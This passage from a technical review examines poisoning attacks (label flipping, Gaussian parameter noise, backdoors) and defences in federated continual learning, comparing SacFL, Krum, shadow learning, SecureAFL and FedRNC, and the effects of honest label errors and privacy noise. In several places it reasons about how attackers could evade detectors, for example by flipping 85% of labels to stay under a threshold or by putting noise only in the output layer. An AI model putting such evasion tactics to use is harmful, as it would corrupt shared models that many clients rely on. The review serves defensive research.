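$$D_z = \frac{1}{jK}\sum_{t<j}\;\sum_{k\le K}\left(1-\frac{\tilde a_k^t}{a_k^t}\right)$$

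Here $K$ is the number of clients, $a_k^t$ is the original accuracy on client $k$'s task $t$, and $\tilde a_k^t$ is the accuracy with the new encoder. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% on one old task and from 50% to 40% on another, the relative losses are 50% and 20%, and $D_z$ is 35%. A task that the model has nearly forgotten counts as much as one it performs well on, so a drop from 5% to 3% counts as a relative loss of 40%.

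In step 4, the client minimises

$$\alpha\,F_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{CE}}$$

$F_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $F_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new encoder's outputs have moved from those of the previous task's encoder. A larger $\alpha$ protects old knowledge better but slows learning, so a false alarm makes an honest client learn more slowly.

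The client detects the change, submits its encoder and limits its own training. This suits a device that follows the protocol but has corrupted data. An attacker who controls the device can skip the report, or submit a clean encoder for the test and a poisoned one afterwards. Krum is the only part of the response that such an attacker can't ignore, and the server turns it on only after the test raises an alarm. The test can't run during the first task, when there are no old decoders to try.

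SacFL also sends clients an encoder that averages the current one with the stored encoders of all earlier tasks, giving each equal weight. During the second task, attackers with 20% of the weight in the current encoder therefore control only 10% of the encoder that clients receive. But in the published algorithm, the server stores the encoder even after an alarm and leaves out only the decoder. An encoder damaged in one task is therefore included in the average for every later task, with a weight of a third in the third task and a tenth in the tenth.

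### Can a threshold separate the two?

Zhong and colleagues tested detection with five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the second task. The table shows the initial degradation of old tasks, in per cent, when the poisoned task began and when the next honest task began. They also ran the test with a backdoor.

| Dataset | Flipped labels | Next honest task | Backdoor | Next honest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
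| CIFAR-10 | 65 | 39 | 61 | 22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 45 | 11 | 70 | 33 |

They set the threshold at 40% because degradation was above that level for all four attacks and below it for all four honest tasks. The highest honest value was 39%, on CIFAR-10, but the other run on that dataset gave 22%. On Fashion-MNIST, the two runs gave 11% and 33%. Since honest results differed by 17 and 22 points between runs, a one-point margin is weak evidence that the threshold reliably separates attacks from honest tasks.

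They also chose the threshold on the same two datasets they used to test the defence, so the results don't show how often it would raise false alarms on other datasets. The threshold for detecting a change of task has the same problem, since they set it separately for each dataset, at 600 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Fashion-MNIST.

If degradation rises linearly with the share of flipped labels, from 11% with none flipped to 45% with all flipped, as the Fashion-MNIST figures would suggest, an attacker could flip 85% of its labels and stay just under the limit. On CIFAR-10, both attackers and honest clients would have almost no room under the limit.

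Flipped labels don't necessarily damage old tasks either. If a client whose labels are consistently permuted still learns useful features, its encoder will work well with the old decoders and pass the test, even though the new decoder learns the wrong labels.

### Accuracy under attack

Zhong and colleagues used three tasks for the comparison with other defences and flipped the labels in the second task. The figures are accuracies across the tasks so far, with the reported error ranges.

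| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SacFL | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |
| Krum | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Median | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |

SacFL comes first on both datasets, but it leads the trimmed mean by only one point on CIFAR-10. Its range overlaps those of the median and the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, and those of Krum and the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST. None of the four defences really worked on Fashion-MNIST, where an accuracy of 15% is close to chance. Guessing would give 10% with all ten classes or 17% with the six classes of the first two tasks.

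The table has no unattacked control, so it can't show how much accuracy SacFL saved. SacFL's lead over Krum also doesn't show that the detection test is useful. SacFL itself uses Krum after raising an alarm, so its advantage must come from other parts, such as the limit on the encoder or the separate decoders, which reduce forgetting even without an attack.

Zhong and colleagues also do not report how many of the 50 clients had flipped labels. They describe the whole second task as adversarial, which could mean that all 50 did, leaving Krum no honest update to choose. If only a tenth did, plain averaging might have done well without any defence. The degradation figures depend less on this number, because the server computes them from a client's encoder before averaging.

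The SacFL paper adds Gaussian noise to images to represent a benign change in conditions, and does not test Gaussian parameter noise. Clients trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, then on images with Gaussian noise, then on images with multiplicative noise, all with correct labels. SacFL ended at 80% accuracy and plain FedAvg at 79%.

SacFL runs its test only after a client reports a new task, and a client that sends random parameters has no reason to report one. If the server ran the test on every upload, it should catch strong parameter noise easily. An encoder full of random numbers would lower accuracy on an old task from, say, 80% to 10%, a degradation of 87.5%. The test might even catch noise too weak to harm the shared model much, because it runs before averaging. With one attacker among five clients, the attacker's encoder contains five times as much noise as the average will.

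### Poison that passes the filter

A filter that works well in every round can still fail over thousands of rounds. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this "backdoor leakage". They trained models on handwritten characters with 3% of the clients in each round malicious. Every existing defence they tried, including Multi-Krum, slowed the backdoor, but after 12,000 rounds it still worked on almost every marked image. With 15% of clients malicious, the backdoor reached a success rate of 100% against Multi-Krum after 1,200 rounds, and 93% on CIFAR-10.

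The data in these runs stayed fixed. "Continual" in the title means training that never stops, and Wang and colleagues distinguish this from continual learning because their model has to fit only the current data. They also leave out attacks that merely lower accuracy. The result therefore applies to label flipping only where the same mechanism is at work.

A backdoor builds up because honest clients have no marked images, and so no data that contradicts it. Suppose the filter misses attackers with 2% of the weight in each round, and each of them returns a parameter set to the attacker's target. If honest clients don't change that parameter, its average moves 2% of the remaining distance to the target per round, covering 18% of the original distance after ten rounds and 87% after a hundred. If honest clients reset the parameter in every round, the average never moves more than 2% of the way.

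Honest clients hold correct labels for a current class, so flipping its labels is much like the case with resets. Once the task ends and only attackers have images of the class, nothing resets the parameter and the effect of the flipped labels can build up. Small amounts of Gaussian noise also accumulate in parameters that are not reset. A filter that misses one noisy client in ten cuts the variance added per round to a tenth, so damage that took ten rounds without a filter takes a hundred.

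Wang and colleagues' own defence, shadow learning, trains two models. The first trains on every client's updates without a filter and supplies most predictions. When it predicts the class that the attacker is suspected of targeting, the server uses the prediction of the second, "shadow" model instead. The shadow model trains only on updates that pass a filter, and its training stops early, before many poisoned updates get through. When the data for the suspected class change, the server trains a new shadow model from scratch.

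Stopping training early works only when attackers are rare. At a malicious share of 3%, the model reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor succeeded at most 1% of the time. At 25%, the model learned the backdoor faster than the real task, so the filter has to reduce the malicious share before early stopping can work.

To test shadow learning on changing data, the researchers cut the number of images of four of the digits to a tenth after 400 rounds. With 15% of clients malicious, shadow learning kept 99.7% accuracy and held the backdoor's success rate to 1%. A version that used the shadow model for all predictions did worse because that model had trained on too few images of those digits. A continual learning system would have this problem with every old task, since a model that starts from scratch has not trained on any of them. Falling back on the unfiltered model makes sense against a backdoor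 with one target class, but much less sense against untargeted label flipping, which corrupts all the classes.

### Attackers and drifting clients together

Few experiments include both malicious clients and honest ones whose data change. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, Alhelou, Singh and Wang (2026) ran one on five Raspberry Pis that learned to detect intrusions in industrial networks. The server measures the norm of each client's weight vector. It uses Krum for that round if any norm exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation, and FedAvg otherwise.

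Two clients attacked, one by multiplying its weights by ten and the other by sign flipping. The second attacker's data also drifted suddenly, and an honest client's data drifted gradually. Alhelou and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.828 over four rounds, compared with 0.837 without attacks or drift. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of intrusions found.)

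They consider it an advantage that Krum filters out outliers whatever their cause, including clients whose data drifts. This is an advantage only if the drifting data should be ignored, and in continual learning a drifting client may be the only source of the next task. The score also fell in every round, from 0.836 to 0.820, but four rounds are too few to tell whether this was due to chance, leakage or the loss of the honest drifting client's training.

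The limit of one standard deviation is very strict for five clients. If honest lengths follow a bell curve, at least one of the five exceeds the limit in most rounds even with no attack. The server would then use Krum most of the time and discard the training of four of the five clients. The experiment can't rule this out, because the algorithm always uses FedAvg in the first round and the server used Krum in the other three.

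Alhelou and colleagues tested neither flipped labels nor Gaussian noise. A client that trains on flipped labels should have a weight vector of normal length, so the test would miss it. The test could also miss a client that replaces its parameters with noise of the same spread, because the noise vector is about as long as an honest client's parameter vector. Krum would easily reject the noise, but it would run only if another client had triggered the switch.

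In separate tests during development, the researchers looked for drift by comparing clients' data with older reference data. Sudden drift in 40% of clients lowered F1 from 0.837 to 0.689. Giving drifting clients less weight and two more training passes raised it to 0.819. Retraining these clients lets the system learn from their drift, which suits continual learning better than removing them. But an attacker with flipped labels would get the same extra training.

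### When updates arrive one at a time

In an asynchronous system, the server updates the model as soon as any client reports, so fast clients don't have to wait for slow ones. But the server then has no group of simultaneous updates to compare, and clients may be working on different tasks at once. Li, Wang and colleagues find in *Cross-task Calibration for Asynchronous Federated Continual Learning* that this mixture of tasks can corrupt the shared model even without an attack. Their method removes the part of each new update that conflicts with earlier tasks. This would also remove some of an attacker's noise, but it wouldn't correct false labels in the new task.

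In *SecureAFL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks in asynchronous federated learning, but the tasks did not change. Ten of the 50 clients were malicious, data were moderately uneven across clients, and updates could be up to ten rounds old. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Method | CIFAR-10: no attack | Flipped labels | Noise | CIFAR-100: no attack | Flipped labels | Noise |
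|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22 | 37 | 80 | 43 | 53 | 90 |
| Kardam | 25 | 33 | 45 | 47 | 48 | 61 |
| BASGD | 29 | 39 | 81 | 52 | 53 | 90 |
| Zeno++ | 23 | 32 | 33 | 48 | 51 | 60 |
| AFLGuard | 25 | 36 | 37 | 43 | 54 | 47 |
| SecureAFL | 23 | 29 | 30 | 43 | 46 | 44 |

The columns without an attack show how much error each defence adds when all clients are honest. BASGD collects updates in groups and takes the median of the group averages. It adds seven points of error on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, and hardly helps against either attack. SecureAFL adds at most one point and has the lowest error under both attacks.

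SecureAFL compares each client with its own past. Let $g$ be the client's new update, $g'$ the last one it sent, and $w$ and $w'$ the shared models from which it computed them. The server calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert g-g'\rVert}{\lVert w-w'\rVert}$$

which measures how abruptly the client's updates change as the model changes. It accepts the update if $\lambda$ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the values so far. About a fifth of updates therefore fail even if every client is honest.

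Suppose a client's consecutive updates normally differ by 0.2 while the model moves by 0.1, so $\lambda$ is 2. When the client starts a new task, its update differs from the last one by 3, so $\lambda$ jumps to 30 and the server rejects the update. But the server compares the next update with the rejected one, which came from the same new task, so $\lambda$ returns to about 2 and that update passes the filter. The filter alone would delay a new task by only one update.

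Fresh Gaussian noise fails SecureAFL's check every time, because each random vector is far from the one before. A client that flips its labels in the same way from the first round should pass, because its updates change smoothly between rounds. To limit the damage from such clients, the server also estimates what all the other clients would have sent, based on their past updates, and takes the median of these estimates and the one real update.

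The median is more of an obstacle to new tasks than the filter is. If one client in 50 starts a new class, the other 49 vectors still come from old tasks, and the median does not reflect the new class until most clients have started it too. The estimates also assume that each client's task stays the same. Even on a fixed task, the average estimation error was 81% of the size of the true update in rounds 200 to 300, and 59% near the end of training. After a change of task, the server would keep reconstructing updates for a task that some clients had already left, which might slow forgetting but would also slow learning of the new task.

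Zeno++ and AFLGuard check updates against a small set of trusted examples on the server. Gao and colleagues found that both became highly vulnerable even to simple attacks when the clients' data were very uneven, because the trusted examples no longer resembled theirs. A new task creates the same mismatch. The loss-based clustering of Kritharakis and colleagues needs only one honest client besides the server, but it also relies on trusted data. A model trained on a new class would do badly on the server's old examples, so an honest client could be put in the rejected group.

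### Which defence for which attack

No experiment has tested these defences against both attacks in federated continual learning, so the entries below are predictions based on the defences' designs and on results from fixed tasks.

| Defence | Large Gaussian noise | Flipped labels | What honest clients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, median, trimmed mean | Stops it if attackers are few enough | Help only if most clients hold the attacked class | New and rare classes |
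| Length of the weights (Alhelou and colleagues) | Stops it unless the noise matches the weights' size | Misses them | Most of their training whenever Krum takes over |
| The client's own past (filter of Gao and colleagues) | Stops it | Misses clients that flip from the start | The first update on a new task |
| Effect on old tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | Stops it if the server tests every upload | Stops them only if old tasks suffer | Speed of learning on unfamiliar tasks |
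| Loss on trusted data (Kritharakis and colleagues) | Stops it | Stops them for classes in the trusted data | Classes that the server has no examples of |

A server can therefore easily block large noise with a limit loose enough to allow updates from new tasks. That limit also lets through some mild noise, which matters mainly for parameters that only old tasks use.

Detecting flipped labels requires comparing clients class by class. Wang and colleagues found that filtering out whole clients fails when honest clients hold different data. When clients sent one average of their internal features over all their images, the backdoor succeeded 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the share of malicious clients. When they sent an average for the suspected class alone, it succeeded only 3% to 11% of the time. Comparing clients by class also keeps a new task from looking suspicious merely because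 it is new. However, each client reveals more about its data, and the method needs several honest clients with the same class, so the server cannot check a new class that only one client has.

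## Honest label errors and privacy noise

Federated systems contain wrong labels and Gaussian noise even when nobody attacks them, because people mislabel data and honest clients add noise to their updates to protect privacy. Researchers have measured both effects in continual systems, where few studies test the attacks directly. Not all of these results apply to attacks, because honest errors and privacy noise usually come from most or all of the clients, while an attacker controls only a few.

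### Labels for classes that have not arrived yet

An annotator who has no category for wolves may label a wolf as a dog. In a continual system, "wolf" may become a category only in a later task, or it may already exist on another client. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FedRNC*, simulated such errors in three steps:

1. They divided the classes of each client's task at random into visible and hidden ones.
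2. They gave every image of a hidden class the label of a randomly chosen visible class.
3. They discarded images until wrong labels made up 20%, 40% or 60% of the data.

Suppose a task has 100 images each of dogs, cats, wolves and lions, and the last two classes are hidden. If the client keeps 50 of the 200 wolf and lion images, all labelled "dog" or "cat", then 50 of its 250 labels (20%) are wrong, and it has no correctly labelled wolves or lions.

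Such errors may do little harm at first, because the model learns the wolves as unusual examples of dogs. The labels conflict once correctly labelled wolves arrive while the clients' replay stores still contain wolves labelled "dog".

The table shows accuracy in per cent as the error rate rises from 20% to 60%, with the same rate on every client. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs. Re-Fed is a replay method like iCaRL. SPR, Kim and colleagues' method, filters its replay store.

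| Method | EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 26.2 → 22.3 | 15.7 → 12.9 | 15.4 → 12.1 |
| EWC | 32.0 → 27.6 | 19.1 → 16.5 | 20.5 → 16.6 |
| iCaRL | 53.0 → 40.3 | 35.0 → 29.1 | 32.5 → 26.7 |
| Re-Fed | 65.0 → 52.5 | 46.7 → 36.6 | 37.2 → 29.4 |
| SPR | 65.4 → 61.9 | 41.3 → 37.5 | 37.0 → 34.7 |
| FedRNC | 71.3 → 71.2 | 45.7 → 44.5 | 40.4 → 39.9 |
| FedRNC with every label corrected | 74.2 → 76.4 | 51.1 → 52.8 | 45.1 → 46.2 |

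Huang and colleagues conclude that methods without stored examples are more robust to label errors. Those methods did lose fewer percentage points of accuracy, but they also started with lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, EWC and Re-Fed lost similar shares of their accuracy, 19% and 21%. Even with 60% of the labels wrong, Re-Fed was more than twice as accurate as EWC on CIFAR-100.

The comparison has no run without the mislabelled images, so the accuracy lost to the first 20% is unknown. In the last row, accuracy rises with the error rate, probably because a higher rate brings in more images of hidden classes, which are useful once they have the right labels.

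To recover those labels, each FedRNC client first separates its examples by loss, since the model fits correctly labelled ones sooner. The clients then compute the average features, or "prototype", of each class from the low-loss examples, and the server averages these prototypes across clients. If a stored example labelled "dog" is closer to the wolf prototype than to the dog prototype, the client can relabel it as a wolf, even if that client has never had a correctly labelled wolf.

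With 60% of labels wrong, FedRNC beat the next best method by five to nine points. With 20% wrong, Re-Fed was one point better than FedRNC on CIFAR-100. Adding the correction to Re-Fed raised its accuracy on EMNIST from 52.5% to 67.1% at the highest error rate. Discarding suspicious examples instead of relabelling them lowered FedRNC's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 40.4% to 35.7%.

### The same number of errors, spread out or concentrated

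Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 images each, and 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Honest mistakes might leave 200 wrong labels on every client, while two attackers would each have 1,000 wrong labels. If the wrong labels follow the same pattern in both cases and the clients average after every step, the model learns the same soft label.

The server has different options, though, because Krum can reject two unusual clients but not ten that are all equally wrong. Honest mistakes also enter every replay store, while an attacker's flipped labels stay in the attacker's own store. The drop in accuracy for iCaRL and Re-Fed therefore probably overstates how much replay would lose under attack.

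Honest labelers also tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as wolves and dogs, whereas an attacker can choose any wrong label. Huang and colleagues' simulation doesn't model this tendency, because it picks the wrong label at random from the visible classes. It is also harsher than Trinh's attack, where the honest clients had correct labels for every class. The accuracies in the table are therefore poor estimates of the damage from label flipping.

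The delay between a wrong label and its effect does carry over. An attacker that already has images of a future class could mislabel them early, when no honest client has correctly labeled examples to counteract the wrong labels. The effect would barely show in accuracy on the current task until the new class arrived.

FedRNC's correction is less useful against an attacker, who can choose not to run it. It could even make matters worse, because honest clients would change their own stored labels according to prototypes that the attacker helps to compute. The server gives equal weight to every client that holds a class, so if three clients hold examples of wolves, an attacker among them can move the wolf prototype any distance by reporting an average that is off by three times that distance. Honest clients might then replace correct labels with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested only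 honest clients with label errors.

### Noisy labels on a fixed task

*FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 methods in static federated learning with 100 clients, ten of them per round. In one test, the share of random label errors rose steadily from zero on the first client to 40% or 80% on the last. In another, human annotators supplied the labels and got about 40% of them wrong. The table gives F1 scores for moderately uneven data.

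| Rule | CIFAR-10: random, 20% on average | Random, 40% | Human, 40% | CIFAR-100: random, 20% on average | Random, 40% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.4 | 54.2 | 83.4 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Median | 70.5 | 56.0 | 81.3 | 33.8 | 21.4 | 47.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.3 | 43.1 | 77.7 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 48.7 |
| Krum | 34.1 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 23.2 |

Human errors did far less damage than random ones at the same average rate. This is surprising because the soft-label theory predicts that repeated confusion of the same two classes does more harm than random flips. The random errors may have done more damage because they were concentrated in some clients. The worst clients had 80% of their labels wrong, while the human errors were spread over all the clients. If so, an attacker's flips should do more harm than the same number of honest mistakes. The benchmark changed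 both the pattern and the concentration of errors, so it can't separate their effects.

When the average error rate was 20%, flipping each class to a single wrong class did no more damage than flipping labels at random. FedAvg scored 76.8 on CIFAR-10 with single-class flips and 73.4 with random flips. This fits the soft-label theory, because even the worst client had only 40% of its labels wrong, so the correct label was still the most common one for each class.

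Krum did worst in every column because it discards nine of the ten clients' models when all ten clients have partly useful data. Even with human errors and evenly distributed data, it scored 75.6 on CIFAR-10 against FedAvg's 88.4.

The benchmark also gives some evidence that wrong labels damage the features a model learns. As the error rate rose, the features varied along fewer independent directions, so they held less information for distinguishing classes. With 20% random label errors, penalizing this reduction in independent directions raised FedAvg's score from 73.4 to 75.7.

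Error rates of this size also occur in data that nobody corrupted deliberately. Jiang and colleagues used a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, labelled from the surrounding text, and roughly 39% of the labels are wrong. Such errors can help an attacker, much as ambiguous images do. If annotators on every client label 40% of wolves as dogs, the model still answers correctly. But if attackers with a fifth of the weight then label all their wolves as dogs, the share labelled "wolf" falls from 60% to 48%, and the model answers "dog".

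### Noise that honest clients add on purpose

Model updates can reveal information about the data behind them. Differential privacy limits this by making the result almost as likely whether or not a particular person or client took part. In the version that Gül, Gülümser and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, describe, a client with update $u$ sends

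$$\tilde u = \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u\rVert / S)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ z^2S^2 I)$$

The fraction "clips" updates, shortening any longer than $S$ to length $S$, which caps the influence of any one client. The second term adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every parameter, where $z$ is the noise multiplier.

For example, the update (6, 8) has length 10. With $S = 5$, clipping halves it to (3, 4). With $z = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, so the client might send (1.2, 6.9).

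When every client adds privacy noise, the noise does more damage than equally strong noise from a single attacker would. With $K$ equally weighted clients, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $zS/\sqrt{K}$, compared with $zS/K$ for a single attacker. For five clients, that is $0.45zS$ against $0.2zS$. Privacy noise also doesn't shrink the model, as replacing parameters does, and the designers choose the noise level to keep the model usable.

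A trusted aggregator can reduce the noise to $zS/K$ by adding it once to the sum of the updates. *Private Computation Space* (2026) compared the two approaches in agricultural systems. In a fine-tuning task, adding noise at every client made the federated model worse than models that each site trained alone, while adding it once during aggregation was workable.

### What privacy noise costs in continual systems

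Ouyang, Han and Liu (2023) describe *Evaluating Differential Privacy in Federated Continual Learning* as the first experimental study of the subject. They conclude that continual learning methods that modify gradients are impractical under privacy noise.

Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*. They divided chest X-rays among four simulated hospitals and trained a shared model to recognise ten findings over three tasks. Their system combines EWC with replay of stored features. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks an image with a finding above one without it. Random guessing scores 50%.

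Without noise, the system reached 86.2% accuracy and forgot 2.0 points. With $z = 0.5$ it reached 85.9% and forgot 2.2, and with $z = 1$ it reached 84.6% and forgot 3.0. If the three tasks count equally, the extra forgetting accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.6 points lost at $z = 1$, and weaker learning accounts for the rest. Leaving out EWC and replay reduced performance much more than the noise did. Plain FedAvg without noise reached 80.4% and forgot 9.7 points.

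Doubling $z$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered AUROC by 1.3 points on the original collection and by 1.2 on X-rays from a different hospital, so the extra noise didn't particularly harm generalisation. Sinhal and colleagues give no error ranges, however, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

These figures probably understate the effect of an attacker's noise. The hospitals add noise to the gradient at every training step, so later steps can correct part of it. Averaging over the 32 images in each batch also reduces the noise. An attacker adds noise after training, so nothing can correct it until the next round.

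Gül and colleagues added noise to finished updates, which is closer to the attack. Five clients learned to classify mental states from brain-wave recordings. With $z = 1$, noise over the model's 23,909 parameters would be about 155 times as long as the longest clipped update. They therefore restricted the noise to the 325 parameters of the output layer and trained for only three rounds. Accuracy was 23.9% both with and without noise, and the increase in forgetting with noise was not statistically significant over four runs. These results don't show that the noise is harmless, because guessing among the five states would already give 20% accuracy.

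In one of their comparisons, noise in the output layer alone did more damage than the same total noise, relative to the update, spread across the whole network. Each of the output layer's 325 parameters then receives noise almost nine times as large, and the layer has little redundancy to absorb it. An attacker who wants to keep the length of its update from standing out might therefore do best to put all its noise in the output layer.

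Every round that uses a client's data uses up some of its privacy budget, the total amount the system may reveal about that data, so the budget can run out over a long sequence of tasks. Once a group has used up its budget, it can no longer contribute, and the model may forget what it learned from that group. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices* (2024) describes variants of replay and of a penalty similar to EWC that reduce this forgetting.

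Privacy noise can also make malicious updates harder to recognise because it makes honest updates differ more from one another. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove a trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), however, examines whether noise can sometimes reduce the downsides of robust aggregation.

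### Evidence from deployed systems

None of the works cited here documents either attack on a deployed federated system. The evidence from practical use, including that from the agricultural systems above, concerns accuracy and privacy. For example, the case study *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) notes that stronger privacy usually requires more noise and can lower accuracy further.

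Besides a study whose description matches Trinh's thesis, the 2024 survey lists another study of federated continual learning that used Gaussian noise and label flipping. The short entry for the other study calls both methods data poisoning, so the noise may have been in the training data instead of the parameters. The entry gives no results.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks. A server can't see the clients' labels, and its operator could easily attribute a loss of one percentage point, about the size Trinh measured, to a change in the data or to honest mistakes. An operator that did notice an attack might not publish it. It is therefore unknown how many clients an attacker could control in practice and whether ordinary monitoring would detect the damage. The common assumption that 20% of clients are malicious is a convention for experiments,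 and no measurement from a deployed system supports or contradicts it.
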